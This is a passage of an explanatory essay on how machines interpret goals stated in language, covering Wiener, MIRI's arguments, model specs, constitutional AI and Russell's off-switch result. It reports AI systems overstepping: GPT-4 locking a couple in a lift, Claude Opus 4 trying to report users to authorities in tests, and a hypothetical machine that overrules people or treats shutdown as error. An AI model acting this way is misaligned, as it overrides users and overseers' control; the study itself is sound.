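No other kind of variable gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the first part of the data as his variable, because once he knows it, the second part adds no information about it. He could also use the second part. For Alice's variable to follow from his in both cases, she must be able to recover it from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both of them use natural latents, each variable determines the other, so they can translate in both directions.

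### Two thousand tosses of a coin

The unknown bias of a coin nearly satisfies both conditions. Suppose the coin is tossed 2,000 times, with the first thousand tosses as one part and the second thousand as the other. If it comes up heads 70% of the time, each half will usually contain between about 670 and 730 heads. Either half therefore usually gives the bias to within roughly three percentage points, so redundancy holds approximately. Mediation holds exactly, because someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the second half from the first. Bob might think in terms of odds of seven to three, or just remember the number of heads in the first half. Alice could estimate the bias well from either.

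How we divide the tosses matters. A single toss gives very little information about the bias, so redundancy would fail badly if we treated each toss as a separate part. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about rolls of a die.

They also calculate the effect of a small failure of redundancy. Carol tosses a coin a thousand times and notes whether most of the tosses were heads. She starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. Another thousand tosses would nearly always have the same majority, unless the coin is close to fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty about a single fair toss. Their theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most twice that, about 0.12 bits. Carol's majority isn't a natural latent, though, because knowing it doesn't make the two batches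 independent. Even if we already know that most tosses were heads, seeing 900 heads in the first batch gives us reason to expect about 900 in the second.

### Concepts without a guarantee

The theorem allows small errors in the two conditions, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions and divide the observations the same way. A person and a model trained on text may meet this assumption for some things they both predict, such as how a news report will continue. They don't meet it for the view along Piccadilly, because the model never predicts that view.

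Many everyday concepts may also fail the redundancy condition. Suppose Alice explains how guests behave at two parties by classing some as sociable and others as shy. Bob has no such concept, and predicts how people will behave at the second party from how they behaved at the first. Their predictions can be identical. But sociable people sometimes have quiet evenings, so nobody could work out from behaviour at the first party whom Alice counts as sociable. With hundreds of parties in each half, sociability could be estimated closely from either half, much as a coin's bias can be estimated from many tosses, but most of us judge people on much less. "Just" is a harder case, because two people might agree about everything that will happen after a prison sentence and still disagree about whether it is just. Their shared predictions therefore don't guarantee that they mean the same thing by the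 word.

Alice and Bob may still understand each other without the guarantee, since Bob may happen to have the concept of sociability too. Even when the guarantee holds, it doesn't settle what their words refer to. If Alice's variable is whether a rabbit is present and Bob's is whether an attached rabbit part is present, each variable determines the other, but this doesn't answer Quine's question of whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to their parts.

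Wentworth and Lorell add that people who have translatable concepts must still find out which word goes with which concept. The cook understands the idea of "nuts or peanuts", but that doesn't help his guest unless he knows that this is what she means by "nuts". Likewise, a chatbot and its user may share a scale of probabilities but put "possible" at different points on it.

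## What can go wrong when a machine is given a goal in ordinary language?

A patient who misreads a chatbot's "possible" can still decide for himself what to do, but people who ask a machine to act for them may not discover a misunderstanding until it has done something they didn't want. People worried about this before any machine could read an English sentence.

### Too many bottles

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it to produce as much as possible. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped six months earlier, he is bankrupt and has a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in stories, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and soon hears that his son has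 died in an accident at work, and that the company is sending him £200 as consolation. Wiener warned that before we start a machine we can't easily stop, we should make certain that its goal is the one we actually want, and not just "a colorful imitation of it".

Both wishes are underspecified, rather than ambiguous or vague, because the owner didn't mention that somebody had to buy the bottles, and the father didn't mention how he was willing to get the money. A human foreman would have understood about the bottles without being told, just as the supplier in Smith's example knows that a refrigerator mustn't throw things across the kitchen.

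Wiener thought an incomplete instruction was most dangerous when people couldn't correct it in time. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy makes a broom carry water and can't stop it. If he had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. Machines that played draughts could already beat their own programmer after ten to twenty hours of practice. Wiener feared that a machine trained on war games might one day sacrifice the country's survival to win a real war on points, if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted.

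### Knowing what people want and wanting it

Some researchers later made this worry central to their work on artificial intelligence. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) imagined an Outcome Pump, a device that makes whatever its user specifies happen. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you ask for her to be far from its centre. The device could do this by throwing her out of the building. It also has a regret button, and it avoids any outcome in which you press it. But it could do that by having a burning beam crush you before you reach the button.

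The language model GPT-4 seemed to show that machines needn't be so literal. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, pointed out that GPT-4 usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to moral questions. He distinguished the problem of making a machine care about what people value from the problem of specifying those values in a form it can use, about as accurately as an ordinary person could judge them. Barnett argued that people at MIRI had expected both problems to be hard, and that GPT-4 showed the problem of specifying values to be easier than they had thought. He did not claim they had expected that machines would never understand us.

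Barnett had some evidence for this. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI discussed a scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's goal left out other things he cared about. Few people would now expect a language model to flood a room when asked to fill a cauldron.

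Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a very intelligent machine to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting a goal into the machine's preferences, not just into its picture of the world. What people want is complicated, so engineers have to get many details into those preferences, and they could get any of them wrong. He compared progress on machine understanding to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be part of such a machine, but a lack of smoother ones isn't what prevents people from building it.

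Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had argued that a very intelligent machine may come to understand "Be friendly" perfectly, but that what it does with that understanding depends on the goals its programmers gave it earlier. They can't solve this by telling it to adopt better goals once it understands them, because it would already have to be built to follow that instruction as they intended. MIRI compared this to people, who don't give up contraception when they learn that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to children.

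People often sum up Bensinger's argument as "the genie knows but doesn't care". Barnett noticed that the genie in Bensinger's essay does care a great deal about the goal its programmers wrote down, just not about what they meant by it. So the example involves a badly specified goal as well as an indifferent machine, and Barnett could fairly say that MIRI had worried about both.

Frege distinguished grasping a thought from judging it to be true, and we can similarly distinguish understanding an instruction from following it. A burglar can understand a "Keep out" sign and ignore it. Yudkowsky is right that a machine's understanding doesn't ensure that it will do what we want. But Barnett's evidence also included GPT-4's behavior, and GPT-4 usually did what its users meant. That is some evidence against the idea that a machine will act like a literal-minded genie, at least for models of that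 kind. It is weaker evidence about a much more capable machine, which might behave differently once people could no longer check or correct it.

### From the wish to the words

Imagine that a company is developing a chatbot for pharmacies, and its director's only written instruction is "Be helpful but avoid harm." Late one night a customer asks whether he can take a sleeping tablet after two glasses of wine. The director would want the chatbot to warn him against it, explain why, and tell him how to reach a pharmacist, but her instruction doesn't mention any of these steps.

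Those words leave out most of what she wanted. The instruction is underspecified, because it doesn't mention pharmacists or cover what to do when a customer wants help with something risky. It is also vague, because it has no clear boundary between harm and mere inconvenience, such as a sleepless night. And "avoid harm" is ambiguous, since it can mean not causing harm or making sure that none occurs. If the customer writes that he has already taken too many tablets, a chatbot that refuses to discuss medicines may cause no harm but also fails to prevent it.

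Models fill many such gaps by guessing. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that language models met 41.1% of the requirements that a prompt left unstated. These guesses were fragile. When the model or the wording of the prompt changed, underspecified prompts were twice as likely to give worse results, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%.

The company might therefore test its chatbot, find that it always mentions the pharmacist, and never learn that this was the model's guess. If the company then switches to a newer model, the advice could disappear even though nobody has changed the instruction. The company was lucky in much the same way as Jones, who thought of the right man while watching television.

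Yang and colleagues found that writing down every requirement didn't consistently help. Models can follow only so many instructions at once, and the requirements may conflict. The team did better with a method that takes the requirements into account when improving a prompt, though its average gain over other methods was only 4.8%. The director would probably do well to state the few requirements that matter most, such as the pharmacist's number, and test whether the chatbot meets the others.

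### From the words to a reading

Once the director has chosen her words, a model still has to work out what they require in a particular conversation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 had to operate a lift according to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. Passengers had mentioned a deadly virus and a lockdown. When a couple who seemed unaware of this asked for the lobby, the model locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It later let them out because keeping them there might do more harm than good.

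Asimov's first law explicitly covers harm that one fails to prevent, so it avoids the ambiguity in the director's instruction. But it doesn't specify how likely or how serious the harm must be, or whether being locked in a lift counts. The conversation shows that making a rule clearer in one respect can leave the most important question open, though a single conversation can't show how often models behave like this.

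To measure such differences, He and colleagues took 56 rules from an early version of the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They asked five openly available language models whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those rules, in more than 85%. One of the two was that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

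These figures sound worse than they are, because one dissenter among five is enough to count as disagreement. Suppose there is a right answer each time, and each model independently gets it wrong with probability *e*. The chance that all five agree is

(1 − e)⁵ + e⁵

If *e* is 0.13, this is about 0.5, so models that were each right 87% of the time would still disagree in about half of the conversations. For them to disagree in 85%, each would have to be wrong about a third of the time. Occasional mistakes could therefore explain much of the disagreement about many rules, but probably not about the rule on humanity's benefit.

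Even there, the models may have interpreted the words in the same way. If someone asks for help with a spreadsheet, a good answer doesn't usually indicate any desire about humanity. One judge might mark the answer as breaking the rule, while another might treat the rule as not applying. He and colleagues point out that training on written principles doesn't include a check on whether a rule applies to a case. The disagreement would then come from a gap in the instructions for using the rule, not from a difference over what "benefit" means.

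To compare how broadly the models read the rules, they also asked each model for a narrow reading and a broad one, then compared these with its reading when it wasn't told which to use. All five models tended to read rules broadly, including one about minimising existential risks to humanity, but most of them read a rule about avoiding "toxicity, racism, sexism, and other forms of harm" narrowly. A customer of the pharmacy couldn't easily predict whether a model would read "avoid harm" narrowly or broadly.

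### From a reading to the training signal

A model that misreads an instruction once may affect one customer, but if a developer uses that reading to train a model, the mistake may affect everyone who uses the trained model. In 2022, Anthropic introduced *constitutional AI*, a method that uses a model's reading of instructions in training.

1. People write a list of principles.
2. A model answers many requests, some of them harmful. A copy of the model criticises each answer in the light of a principle chosen at random, and the model revises its answer.
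3. The developer trains a model on the revised answers.
4. That model produces pairs of answers, and a judge, which is also a language model, chooses the one that better fits a randomly chosen principle.
5. The developer trains the model to produce the kind of answer the judge prefers.

The director's intention enters the training only through the judge's reading of her words. If the judge takes "harm" to mean physical injury in one case and includes hurt feelings in the next, the training rewards both readings. Choosing principles at random adds a different problem. A judge that draws "be helpful" may prefer a frank answer about tablets and wine, while one that draws "avoid harm" may prefer a refusal. Both judges may have understood their principle perfectly, but the list as a whole is underspecified because nobody has decided which principle matters more in this case.

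Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such conflicts. They began with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, someone about to address his company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will cut the company's IT costs by 50%. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value.

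At least two of the twelve models disagreed substantially on more than 220,000 of about 300,000 varied requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. The requests were designed to cause disagreement, so these numbers don't measure how often it arises in ordinary use. They also don't show that the models understood the words differently. Two models could agree about what honesty and obedience require and still give the man different paragraphs, because one puts more weight on honesty.

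OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a long document that describes how its models should behave. Researchers checked answers from five OpenAI models against it, using three language models as judges. An answer failed if most of the judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| 1,000 requests from each group | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
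| Requests that strongly divide the twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Requests that strongly divide the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When the five OpenAI models give more varied answers, it is less common for all five to pass and more common for all five to fail. The first result is unsurprising, since more varied answers are more likely to include a bad one. But they are also more likely to include a good one, so we might have expected all five to fail less often. All five failed on 9.7% of the requests that divided them most. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Model Spec itself is often at fault, and they found principles in it that contradict each other in particular cases. The failure rates alone don't prove this, because the requests that divide the models may simply be harder, and five models from one company may share the same weaknesses.

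The three judges also disagreed with one another. Any two of them gave the same verdict about 70% of the time. Because judges would often agree by chance, researchers usually report a corrected score,

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is how often the judges agree and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.42, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 48% of the time. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to different interpretations of the Model Spec's principles and wording. So at this step there is a real difference in how readers take the words, and it matters because developers use judges of this kind to train models.

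### From training to action

A model trained on a good reading of its instructions can still act badly. Users can sometimes trick a model into ignoring its rules, and models sometimes fail to apply even simple rules consistently. Neither problem necessarily involves meaning. But when a model does something nobody asked for, it can be hard to tell whether it misunderstood its instructions or disregarded them.

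In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities when they seemed to be doing something seriously wrong. This happened in tests that gave the model unusual freedom to act on a computer and instructions such as to take initiative. Researchers suggest that broad principles may lead to this behaviour. A developer who rewards answers that are "less risky for humanity in the long run" might get a model that protects humanity from its users. The researchers admit that it is difficult to show that such principles caused the behaviour.

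The instruction "take initiative" doesn't specify which actions it covers. Most employees who heard it from a new manager would order supplies without asking, but they wouldn't expect it to cover calling the police about the manager. If the model interpreted the instruction to cover that call, it misinterpreted it. If it correctly inferred that the people who wrote the instruction wouldn't want the call, but made it anyway to stop a crime, it interpreted them well enough and gave priority to stopping the crime. Some people would think the call was right, depending on the crime.

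The action is the same in both cases, so we would need other evidence. The testers could ask the model separately what "take initiative" covers. They could also add "Don't contact anyone outside the company" and run the test again. If the model then stopped, the gap in the instruction was probably at least part of the cause. Burge's patient similarly gave up his belief about his thigh once the doctor explained what arthritis is. If the model correctly explained what "take initiative" covers but still sent its report despite the ban, clearer words wouldn't have helped. The test isn't perfect, because a model might understand what people want but obey only when they state it outright.

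A model might also act on strange drives rather than on a reading of its instructions or a considered decision to ignore them. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes the worry that training produces a tangle of such drives, which happen to earn high rewards. These would lead to the same behaviour as a wish to be helpful in familiar situations, but might not in unfamiliar ones or in a much more powerful system. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this worry in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The essay takes it seriously but finds it less alarming than they do, especially for systems of intermediate ability. If the worry is correct, the pharmacy's chatbot could pass every test of what "harm" means even though that meaning has little influence on what it does.

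### Rules for reading the rules

Courts have had to apply unclear laws for centuries, and they use rules of interpretation to do so. For instance, a judge may stick to the ordinary meaning of the text or ask what purpose the law was meant to serve. AI developers have begun to give their models similar guidance.

In its constitution of January 2026, Anthropic mostly explains what it wants and why, whereas He and colleagues tested a short list of principles. Where the document is unclear, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the whole most coherent, based on the text, the reasons it gives and the company's broader intentions. Anthropic also wants Claude to interpret users' requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably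 doesn't want new arguments.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rely more on a ranking of whose instructions take priority. Within that ranking, OpenAI asks the model to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter. The model should tolerate some uncertainty and ask a question mainly when a wrong guess would have serious consequences. If two of the highest-ranking rules conflict, it should do nothing by default.

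The two companies agree that a model shouldn't follow instructions as literally as the magic Wiener described. Anthropic's approach seems better suited to unforeseen cases, because reasons can apply to cases that no rule covers. A ranking makes it easier to predict whose instruction will take priority. But doing nothing is a safe default only when nothing bad will happen in the meantime, and the pharmacy's customer may take the tablet if he gets no answer about the wine.

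These rules need interpretation too. Two people can disagree about which reading is most coherent, or about the spirit of an instruction, just as they can about harm. Kripke's sceptic would add that no further rule can settle how to apply the last one. Guidance can still reduce disagreement in practice, and He and colleagues tested whether it does. They took the five rules that their five judges disagreed about most and told the judges to use one of twelve methods of interpretation, most of them adapted from legal practice.

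They measured disagreement by its entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where each *p* is the share of judges who give a certain verdict. If all five judges agree, H is 0. If they split four to one it is about 0.72, and if they split three to two it is about 0.97. For all five rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no guidance. However, the best method varied from rule to rule, and for the rule about humanity's benefit only a few of the methods helped. A developer would have to test each rule separately, and a method that makes judges agree may still make them agree on the wrong reading.

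### Rewriting a rule until everyone agrees

A developer can also rewrite a rule instead of telling judges how to read it. In tests by He and colleagues, a language model proposed new versions of five other rules. The researchers then measured how much a single judge's verdicts varied when it applied the twelve methods in turn. For the rule "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity", the verdicts had an average entropy of 0.413. This fell to 0.033 when the rule was reworded to require that the response "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". Verdicts on the other four rules also became much more consistent.

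People most easily agree on whether a response follows a rule when almost no response breaks it. Another of the original rules required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the new version requires only that it not "promote or condone" them. A soup recipe doesn't discourage torture, so it's unclear whether it meets the original rule, but it plainly meets the new one. But an answer to a question about torture could also meet the new rule without saying anything against torture. One passage of the paper describes this change in reverse, but the two rules require different things either way.

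The team asked seven people to check whether the rewriting had changed the meaning, and kept only versions in which most of them saw no substantial change. It acknowledged that judges can agree with each other and still misunderstand what the rule's writer wanted. The rewriting therefore seems most useful for finding unclear rules, and someone who knows what the rule is for still has to approve the new wording.

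*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) mentions work by Sarkar and colleagues in which a system rewrote users' instructions to fill in missing details, and the responses improved. The system might fill a gap with something the user didn't want, but it could reduce that risk by showing the user the rewritten instructions before acting on them.

### Examples, limits and questions

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could use cases where judges disagree to find where a document needs clearer definitions or more examples. The director could add the conversation about wine and sleeping tablets to her instruction, with the answer she would have wanted. This would show what she had in mind better than a definition of "harm" would. It also takes little work, and courts use past decisions in a similar way. But every set of examples fits more than one rule, as Kripke's sceptic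 pointed out about addition. The chatbot might learn to warn people about alcohol, or to send everyone who asks about medicine to a pharmacist. A second example, in which it answers a question about cough sweets without sending the person to a pharmacist, would rule out the second rule.

Formal specifications remove more of the doubt, but only where someone can state exactly what they want. Barnett quotes a MIRI paper about a machine that cures cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping people to experiment on. The intended goal may have been to cure cancer without doing anything bad, but nobody has a formula for "anything bad", and MIRI thought that writing out the whole intention for a machine was implausible, if not impossible.

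Limits on what a machine can do are much easier to specify. The pharmacy can deny its chatbot access to medical records, and its bank can refuse any payment above £50. These limits work even if the chatbot misunderstands or disagrees with them, so they help whether it would have misread an instruction or ignored it. But they also block some useful actions, and they don't prevent harm the chatbot can do within them, such as giving bad advice.

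The chatbot can also ask. Suppose a customer with two orders, one for himself and one for his mother, writes, "Please cancel my order." The chatbot thinks there is an 80% chance that he means both orders, since he usually manages them together. Cancelling both is worth 10 to him if that is what he wants, and costs him 20 if it isn't. If the chatbot cancels both at once, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

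If it does nothing, the value is 0. If it asks "Both of them?" and cancels only if he says yes, the value is 0.8 × 10, or 8. So the question is worth asking unless the trouble it causes him is greater than 4. A chatbot that asked before every harmless step would soon cause more trouble than it prevented, which is a good reason to save questions for steps where a mistake would be serious. The chatbot must also detect that there is something to ask about. People rarely ask what a word means when they assume that others use it as they do, and a model that assigns nearly all its probability to one reading won't ask either.

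The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed making this kind of uncertainty a basic part of a machine's design. Instead of giving the machine a fixed goal, engineers would build it to do what people prefer, leave it uncertain about what that is, and have it learn from what people say and do. He and his colleagues showed that such a machine can have a reason to let people switch it off. If U is the unknown value of an action to a person, and the person will allow the action only when U is positive, then

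E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value of letting the person decide, and the right side is the expected value of the better alternative, either acting without permission or doing nothing. Letting the person decide is never worse, and it is better if the machine isn't sure whether U is positive. In the example of the customer's orders, the left side is 8 and the right side is 4.

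The result depends on people knowing what is good for them. Suppose the customer is in a hurry and gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. The expected value of asking falls from 8 to 8 − 12*e*. If he is wrong more than a third of the time, the chatbot does better, by its own estimate, to cancel both orders without asking. A machine that rates people as unreliable may therefore overrule them in what it estimates to be their interest, as GPT-4 did with the couple in the lift.

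The machine may also stop being uncertain about what people want. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to ask them. This does no harm if it has learned correctly. But if its designers gave it a mistaken idea of how people's behaviour reveals their preferences, it could become certain of the wrong thing, and would then treat an attempt to switch it off as a human error.

Stuart Russell's proposal directly addresses Wiener's problem, since nobody has to state a purpose completely before the machine starts work. If the machine in the bottle factory had stopped to ask who would buy all the bottles, it would have saved the owner. But the proposal works only if engineers can give a machine the goal of satisfying people's preferences, and Yudkowsky and Bensinger thought this was the hard part.
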